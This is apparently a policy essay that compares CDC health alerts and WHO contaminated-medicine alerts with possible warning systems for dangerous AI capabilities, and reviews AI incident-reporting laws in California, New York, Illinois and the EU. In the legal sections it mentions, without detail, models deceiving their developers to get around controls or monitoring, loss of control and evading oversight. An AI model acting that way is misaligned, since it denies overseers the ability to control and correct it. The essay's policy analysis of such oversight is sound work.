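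A Utah official who receives an alert at 5 p.m. on a Friday has until 6 p.m. to forward it. An update received at the same time could wait until Wednesday. The official doesn't have to judge how urgent the disease is, because whoever graded the message has already done that. The deadline applies only to forwarding, and recipients don't have to confirm that they have read the message.

CDC has since shortened its definitions. An alert now "conveys the highest level of importance", an advisory gives "important information" and an update gives "updated information". The older wording was better, because a busy doctor mostly wants to know whether to act immediately. Several health departments have kept the older wording. Los Angeles County also gives each grade a colour, from red for an alert to blue for general information (Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Los Angeles Health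 Alert Network*).

### The hantavirus advisory of May 2026

On Friday 8 May 2026, CDC issued a Health Advisory, *2026 Multi-country Hantavirus Cluster Linked to Cruise Ship* (2026), about an outbreak of Andes virus on a cruise ship. People usually catch hantaviruses from infected rodents, but Andes virus is the only one known to spread between people as well.

The advisory began with the established facts. The ship had left Ushuaia, Argentina, on 1 April with 147 people from 23 countries. WHO heard of the outbreak on 2 May, and by 8 May it had counted eight cases, six of them confirmed, and three deaths. Symptoms usually start 4 to 42 days after exposure. About 38% of patients with severe respiratory symptoms die, and there is no specific treatment, although early supportive care helps.

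CDC was less sure who was at risk. It was still investigating which Americans had met an infected passenger, on the ship or on a flight. Nobody knew how much contact the passengers had had with wildlife. Tests can also miss the virus in the first 72 hours of symptoms, so doctors often have to repeat them. CDC nevertheless called the risk to the American public "extremely low at this time".

In its summary, CDC promised recommendations for three groups, but they got very unequal amounts of help:

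- Healthcare providers got detailed instructions. They should consider hantavirus in a patient with matching symptoms who had been in close contact with a suspected or confirmed case in the previous 42 days. They should also test for commoner illnesses such as influenza, put any suspected hantavirus patient in an airborne infection isolation room, and wear a gown, gloves, eye protection and a respirator.
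- Laboratories found out where antibody tests were available. The promised advice on handling samples safely was missing.
- Health departments got a link to the case definition and reporting rules.

Three days later CDC used a separate mailing list to send laboratory staff a notice about the outbreak (CDC (2026)). The notice referred them back to the advisory for recommendations, and having a channel for each audience achieves little if they all carry the same text.

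CDC gave the number of its emergency operations centre and a link to state and local contacts for questions about sending in a specimen. It did not explicitly ask clinicians to report suspected cases. Its list of exposures also did not include having been on the ship, so a passenger who didn't realise that a fellow diner was ill could have fallen outside the criteria.

CDC corrected both points in a Health Update on 18 May (CDC, *2026 Hantavirus Outbreak*, 2026). It asked clinicians to report suspected cases to their health department immediately, and to consider Andes virus in anyone with symptoms who had been on the ship. It also warned that a test designed for Andes virus might miss the hantaviruses that American rodents carry. The United States still had no confirmed cases linked to the ship, so the gaps in the first message probably did no harm.

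### Local additions and a lost weekend

State health departments adapted the advisory for local use. The Alaska Section of Epidemiology (2026) added a note that the risk to Alaska was very low, with daytime and after-hours numbers to call. Iowa added its own history of 12 hantavirus cases from 1993 to 2023 and one more in 2026, and replaced CDC's contact details with its own. These small changes cover what a local doctor is likely to ask first. At the top of a later message, Pennsylvania's health secretary asked hospitals to share it with all their medical, paediatric, nursing and laboratory staff (Bogen (2026), in *Multi-country Hantavirus Cluster Linked to Cruise Ship Update*).

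CDC issued the advisory on Friday 8 May, and Alaska and Iowa both relayed it three days later, on Monday 11 May. Utah's rule, which doesn't bind other states, would have allowed 24 hours. The Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services (2026) forwarded the update of Monday 18 May the same day, although an update is a lower grade than an advisory. In these few examples, the speed of the relay depended more on the day of the week than on the grade.

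Critics were more concerned about the delay before 8 May. WHO had published its own notice four days before CDC's advisory. The news site NOTUS quoted a social media post by Krutika Kuppalli, a former WHO medical officer, saying "that delay matters".

A CDC spokesperson told the site that the response had not been meaningfully late. KFF's *The Hantavirus Outbreak Is a Test Case for the U.S. Public Health Response* suggests that the US withdrawal from WHO had closed some of CDC's direct lines of communication and pushed its staff towards informal ones, a possible cause of any delay.

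### Whether anyone reads the messages

There is surprisingly little research on whether such a large system works. In *Public Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Communications with Health Care Providers*, Revere, Nelson and colleagues (2011) searched for every published account of a system that health agencies use to send emergency messages to clinicians. They found 25 systems. Only nine had been evaluated, and only two of those evaluations were detailed enough to judge the method. In one of these, health officials faxed physicians twice during an outbreak of Q fever, a bacterial infection, asking for blood samples from patients who fitted a description. Doctors then tested significantly more patients than in a comparable fortnight a year earlier.

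The review also describes a survey in Kentucky during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Of the local health departments that responded, 81% rated their ability to get information to clinicians as very good or excellent. But only 52% of physicians and 16% of pharmacists said they had received anything about the new virus from a local health department, which suggests that senders are poor judges of how many people they reach.

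The best evidence on memory comes from a four-year University of Washington trial that enrolled 848 health workers (Baseman, Revere and colleagues, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of the Effectiveness of Traditional and Mobile Public Health Communications*). *Public health communications and alert fatigue* (Baseman, Revere and colleagues, 2013) covers the part of the trial on alert fatigue, the tendency to miss or ignore messages when there are too many. It analysed 528 physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants, pharmacists and vets in King County, which includes Seattle. The researchers randomly assigned them to get messages by email, fax or text, or to a control group that got none.

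The messages concerned real health events and went out about once a quarter. Five to ten days after each one, interviewers phoned the participants and asked what they remembered. To catch people who said yes to be agreeable, the interviewers also asked about a topic that no message had covered. Of those who recognised the real topic after prompting, 28% also claimed to remember the fake one, and the researchers did not count their answers as correct.

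Meanwhile, the county health department was sending its own emails to subscribers. The researchers counted these around each study message:

| Study message | Average county emails per week to each subscriber | Correct recall among participants who remembered getting any message |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.13 | 52.7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 74.9% |
| 4 | 0.35 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 57.3% |

Participants who received more emails from the county were less likely to recall a message's topic. Some topics are easier to remember than others, so the researchers adjusted for the message. Each extra email per week lowered the odds of correct recall by 41.2% (95% confidence interval 13% to 61%). If 60 out of 100 people would normally remember the topic, one extra email per week would reduce that to about 47.

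Neither the delivery method nor the participant's profession, age or sex made a detectable difference to this effect. Sending the same number of messages by text instead of email therefore seems unlikely to solve the problem.

The 41% figure is uncertain because the researchers randomised the delivery method but had no control over how many emails the county sent or who subscribed to them. Only 24% of participants subscribed, and they may have differed from the others in ways that affect memory. None of the study messages was an emergency alert, and forgetting a topic after a week doesn't prove that a doctor failed to act on it. The county also rarely sent much more than one email a week, so the study provides no evidence about the effect of ten. The results are reasonable evidence that extra messages reduce recall even at low volumes, but only weakly indicate by how much.

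### Fewer alerts after January 2025

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, the acting health secretary, Dorothy Fink, ordered federal health agencies to stop issuing public documents and communications until a presidential appointee had approved them. The order ran until 1 February and covered emails to mailing lists. It affected HAN advisories and CDC's weekly scientific bulletin, according to CIDRAP News' *Scope of the communications hold on federal health agencies expands*. The health department described it as a pause on "mass communications and public appearances" with an exception for emergencies (OPB's *Under communications freeze, CDC updates some important health data but not others* (2025)). The exception offers limited reassurance because an advisory is often most useful before anyone is sure there is an emergency.

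The formal pause lasted less than two weeks, but CDC sent only six HAN messages in 2025. Connecticut Public's *A drop in CDC health alerts leaves doctors 'flying blind'* (2026) reports that it usually sends many more, sometimes dozens. By early February 2026, CDC had sent none about that winter's severe flu season and none about measles since March 2025, despite a large measles outbreak in South Carolina. Debra Houry, who resigned as CDC's chief medical officer in August 2025, blamed mass firings and control by political appointees. A health department spokesman called claims that CDC had pulled back "false". Fortune (2026) reports that the administration had laid off thousands of CDC staff and had at times restricted its scientists from talking to colleagues abroad.

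These causes are hard to separate. The job losses may have left fewer people to draft messages, or officials may have refused to clear them. The number also varies from year to year. But six messages is about one every two months, far too few to justify as a precaution against alert fatigue. The decline resembles the one at Canada's GPHIN, which issued fewer and fewer alerts after managers took over their approval.

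The network has recovered a little. Missouri's list of past messages dates number 526 to 20 January 2026, and CDC issued number 534 on 4 December, which suggests nine messages so far this year. They range from one about the cruise ship to CDC's *Risk of Severe Arboviral Disease in Patients Receiving B Cell-Depleting or Modulating Medications* (2026), a warning for doctors whose patients take certain drugs that weaken the immune system. The December message, CDC's *Ongoing Measles Transmission in the United States* (2026), was a Health Advisory. By then the country had recorded 6,943 measles cases in 2026, the most in 35 years, and had lost its official measles elimination status. CDC can still deliver messages through the network, but it is less certain that it will send them early.

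### What an AI warning service could copy

Grades would be useful for capability warnings if each one came with an action and a deadline. The grade should depend on what the recipient can usefully do and how soon, rather than on how frightening the capability is. A hospital can do almost nothing within an hour about a model that gives good advice on growing a pathogen, while an electricity company can take an exposed control system off the internet that afternoon. Under this rule, one finding might be an alert for electricity companies and an update for hospitals. CDC's practice of giving each message a single grade doesn't allow for this.

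Each audience also needs its own instructions. The hantavirus advisory does this well for clinicians but poorly for laboratories. Drafters could avoid this problem by giving every group they name something to do, or stating that it need do nothing yet. National agencies could add local contacts, as Iowa and Alaska did, but a top-grade warning should go to the agencies and directly to the organisations at risk at the same time, so that a weekend doesn't delay it.

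HAN messages are public, and any warning sent to a million recipients would be public in practice. An AI version would therefore have to leave out the method used to elicit the dangerous capability.

Corrections need more thought for AI than for disease. CDC numbers its messages and cited the number of the May advisory in its update, so readers could tell which advice had changed, but it has no separate grade for withdrawing a warning. An AI service would need one, because a second laboratory may show that the first result came from a faulty test. The withdrawal should go through every relay that carried the original. Valid warnings will also accumulate unless defenders fix the weaknesses that make the capabilities dangerous, because outbreaks end but a capability in published weights stays there.

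That makes volume the hardest part to manage. The earlier example of 1,000 worrying findings a year, filtered as accurately as Annex 2 filters disease events, would produce about 12 warnings a week. Nobody has tested how well recipients remember warnings at that rate, but the King County results give little reason for optimism. The service could limit interruptions by sending only the top two grades to phones and inboxes and putting everything else on a searchable list, where a security team can look up the models and software it cares about. This would be better than a fixed annual quota, which would give officials one more excuse to hold back a warning they would rather not send.

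## Contaminated cough syrups: warning about a product already in circulation

A contaminated medicine resembles published model weights more closely than an outbreak does. A company makes the medicine and ships it across borders, and by the time anyone finds the fault, nobody knows how many households have a bottle. A warning about a medicine, unlike one about an infection, has to tell people exactly which product to avoid.

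These cases involve diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, toxic solvents found in antifreeze and brake fluid. Liquid medicines need a safe solvent, often propylene glycol. The toxic ones cost less than half as much, according to Medical Brief's *WHO alert after more contaminated Indian cough syrups detected*, so some manufacturers or their suppliers substitute them. Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children* reports at least 15 major outbreaks of poisoning since 1937, when a tainted medicine killed 107 people in the United States.

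### How a report becomes an alert

In 2013, WHO launched a surveillance system for substandard medicines, which are authorised but fail their quality standards, and falsified ones, which someone has deliberately misrepresented. WHO (2017) describes four steps. First, someone such as a patient, nurse or customs officer reports a suspect product to the national medicines regulator. The regulator assesses the report and responds. A trained official there searches WHO's database for similar cases and files a report. WHO then offers help, including access to laboratories, and in serious cases issues a public Medical Product Alert.

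The database search helped in 2013, when a hospital in Paraguay admitted 44 children who were struggling to breathe after taking cough syrup. Cough syrup had killed 60 adults in Pakistan some months earlier. Different companies had made the syrups, but import records showed that both had bought an ingredient from the same Indian manufacturer, with the same batch number. Doctors in Paraguay had the right antidote within days, and the children survived. WHO then listed the other suspect batches, and companies in Colombia and Peru recalled their syrups before any reached patients, but nobody traced the batches that went to the Middle East.

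Before issuing an alert, WHO considers six questions, which it sets out in *Substandard and falsified medical products* (2019):

- Has someone validated the report?
- Is there a genuine and significant risk to public health?
- Does the risk extend beyond the country where the product turned up?
- Has anyone already issued a warning, and where?
- Have adequate steps already removed the product from the supply chain?
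- Is the report recent, or is the product probably still in circulation?

WHO always contacts the genuine manufacturer when considering a global alert, but the manufacturer's agreement is not one of the criteria for issuing it. WHO leaves criminal investigation to states.

WHO's *Global Surveillance and Monitoring System for substandard and falsified medical products* (2024) records 877 incidents but only 32 alerts between August 2017 and December 2021. That is about seven alerts a year, few enough for a clinician or regulator to read each one properly. All 32 concerned falsified products, unlike the 2022 alert about the Gambia.

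Laboratory confirmation is often the weak step. When WHO staff reviewed the first 314 suspect products in March 2014, just over half had received only a visual inspection.

### The Gambia in 2022

Most of these dates come from Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues (2023), in *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications*.

- **21 June:** Syrups made by Maiden Pharmaceuticals, a company in the Indian state of Haryana, enter the Gambia.
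- **26 July:** A kidney specialist at the country's only teaching hospital warns the health ministry about a cluster of young children with kidney failure.
- **12 August:** The count reaches 37 cases and 30 deaths.
- **23 August:** The ministry asks CDC for help.
- **7 September:** The ministry tells the public to stop using paracetamol syrups. It adds promethazine syrups on 16 September, the day CDC's team arrives.
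- **4 October:** After laboratory tests, the ministry suspends imports of all Maiden's medicines.
- **5 October:** WHO issues a worldwide alert about four of the company's syrups.

The ministry took its first precaution 43 days after the specialist's warning, based on what doctors had heard from parents. WHO could not name a product until four weeks later, and the alert came 71 days after the warning. By 29 September, the ministry had counted 78 suspected cases and 66 deaths.

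Part of the delay occurred because it was hard to work out which product was responsible. All 26 caregivers whose interviews the investigators analysed had given their child a syrup, but only 14 could name the manufacturer of at least one medicine. The ministry and WHO had 23 medicines tested at laboratories in Ghana, France and Switzerland, and four contained the toxic solvents.

Other regulators could then repeat the warning with details a pharmacist could check. FDA Philippines, for example, published lot numbers and expiry dates. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, said none of the four syrups was authorised in the UK, but told anyone who had bought one in the Gambia or through informal routes not to use it.

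In the Gambia, health workers and charities went from house to house collecting Maiden's products and all other paracetamol, promethazine and cough syrups. New cases fell rapidly after the recall.

When WHO published *Medical Product Alert N°6/2022* (2022), Maiden had not given the agency any guarantees about the products' safety. In December 2022 India's drugs regulator told WHO that Indian tests of the same syrups had found no contamination. The Indian tests used samples kept at the factory, while WHO's results came from bottles collected in the Gambia, so each side could stand by its result.

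### How many deaths the syrups caused

Later research supports the alert but leaves the death toll uncertain. *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* (Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues, 2025) compared 63 children who had kidney failure with 258 from the same villages who did not. Of the sick children, 59% had taken at least one of the four syrups, compared with 6% of the others. After adjustment for age, other medicines and two further factors, children who had taken the syrups had 9.7 times the odds of kidney failure (95% confidence interval 4.25 to 23.10). A different statistical method gave a much smaller increase, of 1.76 times.

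About 40% of the sick children had no reported exposure to the syrups. A separate panel of experts attributed 56 cases and 22 deaths to the syrups and could not confirm exposure in another 34 cases. Some parents may have forgotten what they gave their children, and doctors looking for kidney failure probably also found cases with ordinary causes. Bittaye and colleagues conclude that the syrups caused at least 60% of the cases. The familiar figure of 66 deaths is the number reported during the outbreak, and investigators could firmly tie far fewer deaths to the syrups.

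WHO did not need to settle this before warning anyone, because the laboratories had found poison in the bottles.

### The alerts that followed

By January 2023, at least seven countries had reported contaminated syrups, and three of them had recorded a combined total of more than 300 deaths, according to PAHO's *WHO urges action to protect children from contaminated medicines*. The table covers five cases with a reasonable starting date.

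| Where the syrups turned up | Reported deaths | First warning | WHO alert | Delay |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| The Gambia | 66 | 26 July 2022, a doctor's report | 5 October 2022 | 71 days |
| Indonesia | About 203 | 20 October 2022, the regulator's public report | 2 November 2022 | 13 days |
| Cameroon | 6 | April 2023, the regulator's investigation | July 2023 | About 3 months |
| Maldives and four other countries | None | November 2023, a routine test | December 2023 | About a month |
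| India | 26 | 30 September 2025, clusters that WHO noticed | 13 October 2025 | 13 days |

The two shortest delays, Indonesia's and India's, would be longer if they were counted from when a doctor first became worried. Indonesia's count starts when the regulator made the problem public, and India's starts when WHO noticed that children were already dying.

The Indonesian dates come from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indonesia* (2022), and the death figures come from WHO slides. WHO also issued an alert in January 2023 about Indian-made syrups in Uzbekistan, where around 18 children had died, according to The Quint. Later that year, it issued more alerts about syrups in the Pacific and the Eastern Mediterranean. The research data organisation IDDO includes these alerts in its list, *Medical Product Alerts*.

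Bizcommunity reports that the syrup in Cameroon contained up to 28.6% diethylene glycol, against a limit of 0.1%. Medical Brief's *Cameroon children's deaths linked to toxic cough syrup* reports that the label named an English manufacturer that, according to Britain's regulator, did not exist. WHO therefore had no manufacturer to question. Anyone warning about an AI model that an anonymous user has modified and uploaded will have the same problem.

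The Maldives case is the closest to a capability warning. The country's regulator found ethylene glycol in a Pakistani syrup during a routine examination, and Australia's regulator confirmed the finding. WHO issued its alert although it had received no reports of harm, according to The Express Tribune. FDA Philippines lists one batch as having reached Belize, Fiji, Laos, the Maldives and Pakistan.

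In April 2024, WHO warned drug makers about drums of propylene glycol with false Dow Chemical labels. Pakistan's regulator had found high levels of ethylene glycol in the drums (The Business Standard's *WHO warns of falsified cough syrup ingredients seized in Pakistan*). A warning about an ingredient can protect patients who use many brands, if manufacturers check their supplies.

The Indian case of 2025 involved three syrups, Coldrif, Respifresh TR and ReLife. India's regulator reported the contamination on 8 October, eight days after WHO noticed the clusters, and WHO published *Medical Product Alert N°5/2025* (2025) five days later. Indian authorities halted production at the sites concerned, recalled the syrups and told WHO that none had been exported, according to RAPS's *WHO raises alert over DEG contaminated cough syrup*. WHO still warned other countries, which was sensible because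 official export records would miss bottles that people carried or smuggled over a border.

WHO has since issued alerts about other products, including copies of a breast cancer drug (*Medical Product Alert N°7/2025* (2025)) and medical-scan injections that contained metal particles (*Medical Product Alert N°1/2026* (2026)).

### Why the poisonings kept happening

The alerts helped regulators remove particular products but did little about the reasons manufacturers used toxic solvents. These solvents remained cheap, and many governments could not test the products on sale. At the end of 2021, only 28% of WHO's member states had a stable, well-functioning system for regulating medicines. Bastani and colleagues add that medicines made for export may face weaker standards than medicines sold at home.

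India made the opposite distinction in June 2023, when it began requiring a government-approved laboratory to test cough syrups before export. The rule did not cover syrups sold within India, where the children died in 2025. In June 2026 the government also restricted sales. Deccan Chronicle's *Cough Syrups To Be Available Only With Doctor's Prescription* (2026) describes a prescription requirement, while Ensegundos' *Los jarabes para la tos que han matado 20 niños* (2026) describes a restriction to licensed pharmacies. Either rule should reduce careless use, but neither makes contaminated syrup less poisonous.

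Punishment has been uneven. Goyal and Raju found in *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability* (2026) that Maiden and two other companies linked to earlier deaths had faced no consequences in India. But after the Coldrif deaths, the authorities revoked the manufacturer's licence and arrested its owner (Moneylife's *WHO Flags Coldrif, Respifresh TR and ReLife Syrups, after Child Deaths*).

Police also arrested a paediatrician, Praveen Soni, for allegedly continuing to prescribe the syrup. India's Supreme Court refused him bail on 6 November 2026 (Hindustan Times, *SC rejects bail plea of doctor accused of prescribing cough syrup*, 2026). In the Gambia, a doctor's report started the investigation. Whatever the merits of the case against Soni, a doctor who begins to suspect a medicine they have prescribed may now hesitate to report it.

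Broad recalls can also cause harm. After falsified diazepam, a sedative, put 930 people in hospital in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the regulator recalled all diazepam in the area. WHO thought this might have worsened shortages and made it easier to sell more falsified pills. A government that told everyone to stop using a family of AI models could likewise push some users towards obscure, untested copies.

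### Batch numbers and file hashes

The closest equivalent of a batch number for AI weights is a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing even one number in the weights changes the hash. A security team can therefore quickly check whether it has the exact file named in a warning. A hash is more reliable than a batch number, which a criminal can print on any label.

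But a hash identifies only exact copies. People routinely train downloaded models further, compress them to run on cheaper computers or merge them with other models. Each modified copy has a new hash and may still have the dangerous capability. Someone could evade a list of hashes by changing a single number in the model.

People who falsify medicines adapt to warnings too. After a charity in Cameroon found malaria pills with a logo that resembled WHO's, WHO issued a regional alert, and two months later Ghana seized 64,000 doses of a similar product. Pills with the fake logo then appeared in Liberia and Niger. A later version in Mali had a logo different enough to get past retailers who knew about the first version. WHO reports that police have found regulators' alerts on the laptops of people arrested for falsifying medicines.

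A warning about weights should therefore list the hashes of the original files, name the model they come from, and cover its modified versions. Naming the model would link those versions, as the ingredient batch linked Pakistan to Paraguay. Public model libraries often show which model an uploaded copy came from, but that information may be missing or false. A laboratory can also compare the numbers in two sets of weights, which often reveals a common origin unless someone has changed them heavily.

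Confirming that a model is derived from a dangerous one does not prove that it is dangerous too, because compression can weaken a capability and further training can remove or strengthen it. The safest default is to treat modified versions as affected until someone tests them. Testing them will be harder than testing syrup, because chemists can measure diethylene glycol against the 0.1% limit, but there is no comparable limit for a hacking capability.

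| | Contaminated syrup | Dangerous weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifier | Batch number | File hash |
| Altered versions | New labels or packaging | Retrained, compressed or merged copies with new hashes |
| Supply after discovery | Falls as people use, return or destroy bottles | Can grow without limit |
| Expiry | Printed on the bottle | None |
| What most holders want | To get rid of it | To keep using it |

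WHO's six questions would also screen out fewer cases if applied to published model weights, because the risk almost always extends beyond one country, the file is still in circulation, and no step can remove every copy. Officials would mainly have to decide whether the finding is valid, how serious it is and whether an earlier warning already covers it. The test of seriousness would need to be stricter, as it would in an AI version of Annex 2.

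The last row of the table matters most for what a public warning can do. A parent who learns that a syrup is poisonous will stop giving it to their child, so publicity reduces the danger even where inspectors never go. But someone who wants to attack a power grid may respond to a warning about a model by downloading it. Honest companies that run the model can add safeguards or switch to another one, but the warning also has to reach the model's potential victims, most of whom will never have had a copy.

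## AI reporting laws and two proposals for escalating dangerous findings

A medicines regulator can warn other countries about a harmful syrup only after somebody has reported it. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain events to a government. California's law has applied since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators wrote the reporting requirements mostly with accidents and attacks in mind, so developers usually don't have to report a model that could do something terrible but hasn't yet.

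### California's fifteen days

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, puts the duty on a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer must report any "critical safety incident" involving its own frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

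- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's handling of the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a gang uses a model to write attack code but directs the attack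 itself, the definition may therefore not cover the attack, however much damage it does.

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights in January. In March a university group tells the company that, after some further training, the model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. As far as anyone knows, nobody has tried. The company has no duty to report this, because nobody stole the weights and nobody has been hurt. The fourth kind of incident doesn't require a victim, but it covers only deception of the developer, and not deception that appears in a test designed to elicit it. A developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours about an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if the risk comes from a critical safety incident, and there hasn't been one here.

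Some other parts of SB 53 come closer to a capability warning. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a frontier model. But if the model later turns out to be more dangerous, the developer doesn't have to revise the summary unless it releases a substantially modified version. Large developers also send the Office confidential summaries, normally every three months, about risks from their own internal use of models, which doesn't include a stranger's use of a downloaded copy. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the company in the example would have to stop claiming that its model can't help with nerve agents, though it could stay silent on the subject.

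The whistleblower rules go furthest because they protect employees who warn about dangerous capabilities that the employer has no duty to report. An employee whose job is to manage these risks may tell the state's Attorney General or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed.

The university group has no duty to report. Members of the public can use the state's reporting form, but the Office has to review only reports from developers.

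Many downloadable models may fall outside the law because they were trained with less computing power than its threshold, though such models can still be dangerous. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions each year.

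The Office and the Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, but foreign governments are not among the listed recipients. The Office will publish an annual summary from 2027, but it will anonymise and combine the incidents, so a health ministry abroad probably couldn't tell from it which model posed a risk.

### The trigger New York repealed

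New York briefly had a wider reporting trigger. When the governor signed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) on 19 December 2025, a reportable "safety incident" included an event suggesting that a model *could* cause critical harm, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. In an earlier draft from the New York State Senate, reportable events included malicious use, the theft or inadvertent release of weights, the failure of a technical control, and a model acting without a user's request, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

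Even this wording doesn't fit laboratory findings well. A new way to bypass a hosted model's safeguards would probably have counted as the failure of a control. But a capability elicited from published weights might not have matched anything on the list, because the release was deliberate and the weights may have had no working safeguards to fail. The wording was still the closest any of the three states came to requiring capability warnings.

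The governor negotiated an amendment with lawmakers and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It replaced the act's whole text before any of it took effect. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) now match California's four kinds of incident, including the requirement of death or bodily injury when someone steals model weights. The findings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still state that reporting helps the government to monitor "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". It is hard to see how reporting will do this if companies only have to report after someone is hurt.

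New York improved on California's deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it did. The second starting point addresses a weakness of the International Health Regulations, whose 24-hour deadline starts only when the government finishes its assessment. But the law joins the two with "or", so a developer that wants more time will argue for the later one.

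Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office may, at its discretion, share them with "other governmental entities", a phrase that could include foreign governments. The factors it may weigh include the severity of the incident and any continuing risk, so it could justify warning the Canadian or British government, but it has no obligation to do so.

The office can also write rules, including additional reporting requirements that help safety and transparency, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). This power might be enough to restore a capability trigger without a new statute, although a developer could argue in court that the legislature had just removed one. California's agencies have less discretion because SB 53 leaves changes to its definitions to the legislature, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE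 Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows.

### Illinois and other people's modifications

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same four kinds of incident. Developers must report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The act omits New York's other starting point for the 72 hours. Officials may share reports with the same kinds of recipients as in California, and here too the law doesn't require anyone to notify a foreign government.

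From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed their published safety frameworks, including their plans for assessing dangerous capabilities. The audit could expose a company that tests carelessly to avoid finding anything, but a yearly check would be a slow way to learn of a danger.

Among the states, Illinois has the drafting history that deals most directly with modified weights. Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, would have excluded the original trainer from the definition of a frontier developer when an unaffiliated person creates a modified version. That person would have become responsible instead, but only if they met the computing threshold for the modified version. The enacted definition has no such clause, so if someone retrains a downloaded model and it hurts people,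 it is unclear whether the harm involves one of the original company's "own" models. The company will presumably argue that it doesn't, and the person who retrained the model will rarely have used close to 10^26 operations, so there may be nobody with a duty to report.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold a tenth of the American one. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, and it does not exempt such models for being open. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

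But the definition of a serious incident again requires harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights law (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*). The other three categories are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment.

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, which gives developers one way to show that they comply. It turns "without undue delay" into deadlines that run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

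| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---:|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The shortest reporting deadline is for incidents involving infrastructure, and deaths have a longer one. This makes sense for a warning system, because other operators may be running the same software and can still protect it.

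A different part of the Code comes closest to covering a dangerous capability that hasn't harmed anyone. Before selling or publishing a model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think the explanation no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include better evaluation methods and changes in what a model can do after further training or with new tools. In the nerve agent example, the signatory would probably have to send an update, since its January explanation would have assumed that the model lacked this capability.

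That is a real capability trigger, but the company decides whether the new evidence materially undermines its own argument, and it has a "reasonable" time to finish the update. The Code also binds only its signatories. Meta, long the leading American publisher of open weights, declined to sign in July 2025, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The AI Act still applies to those companies if they offer models in the EU, but they can comply in another way.

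### The qualified alert

The AI Act also has a warning route that doesn't depend on the developer. The Commission has recruited a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose tasks include warning the AI Office about systemic risks (European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*). Article 90 lets the panel send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model meets the conditions for being classed as a systemic risk or "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*).

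The panel can send an alert on suspicion alone, even if nobody has been hurt, and it doesn't need the company's consent. The alert must give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the model's provider, according to ai-act-law.eu. The panel may include information it gathered on its own initiative, such as the results of tests its members ran on downloaded weights. If an anonymous user uploaded a modified model, the panel might have to name the original developer as the contact, which could at least help investigators trace the model's origin.

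A qualified alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members (Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*). That means 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled, and a member who is travelling or doesn't answer email in effect votes no. The regulation justifies the majority requirement by the consequences an alert could have for the provider (Springlex, 2025), which evidently mattered more than speed. The panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November 2026 (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). It can presumably vote between meetings, and would need to if a finding were urgent.

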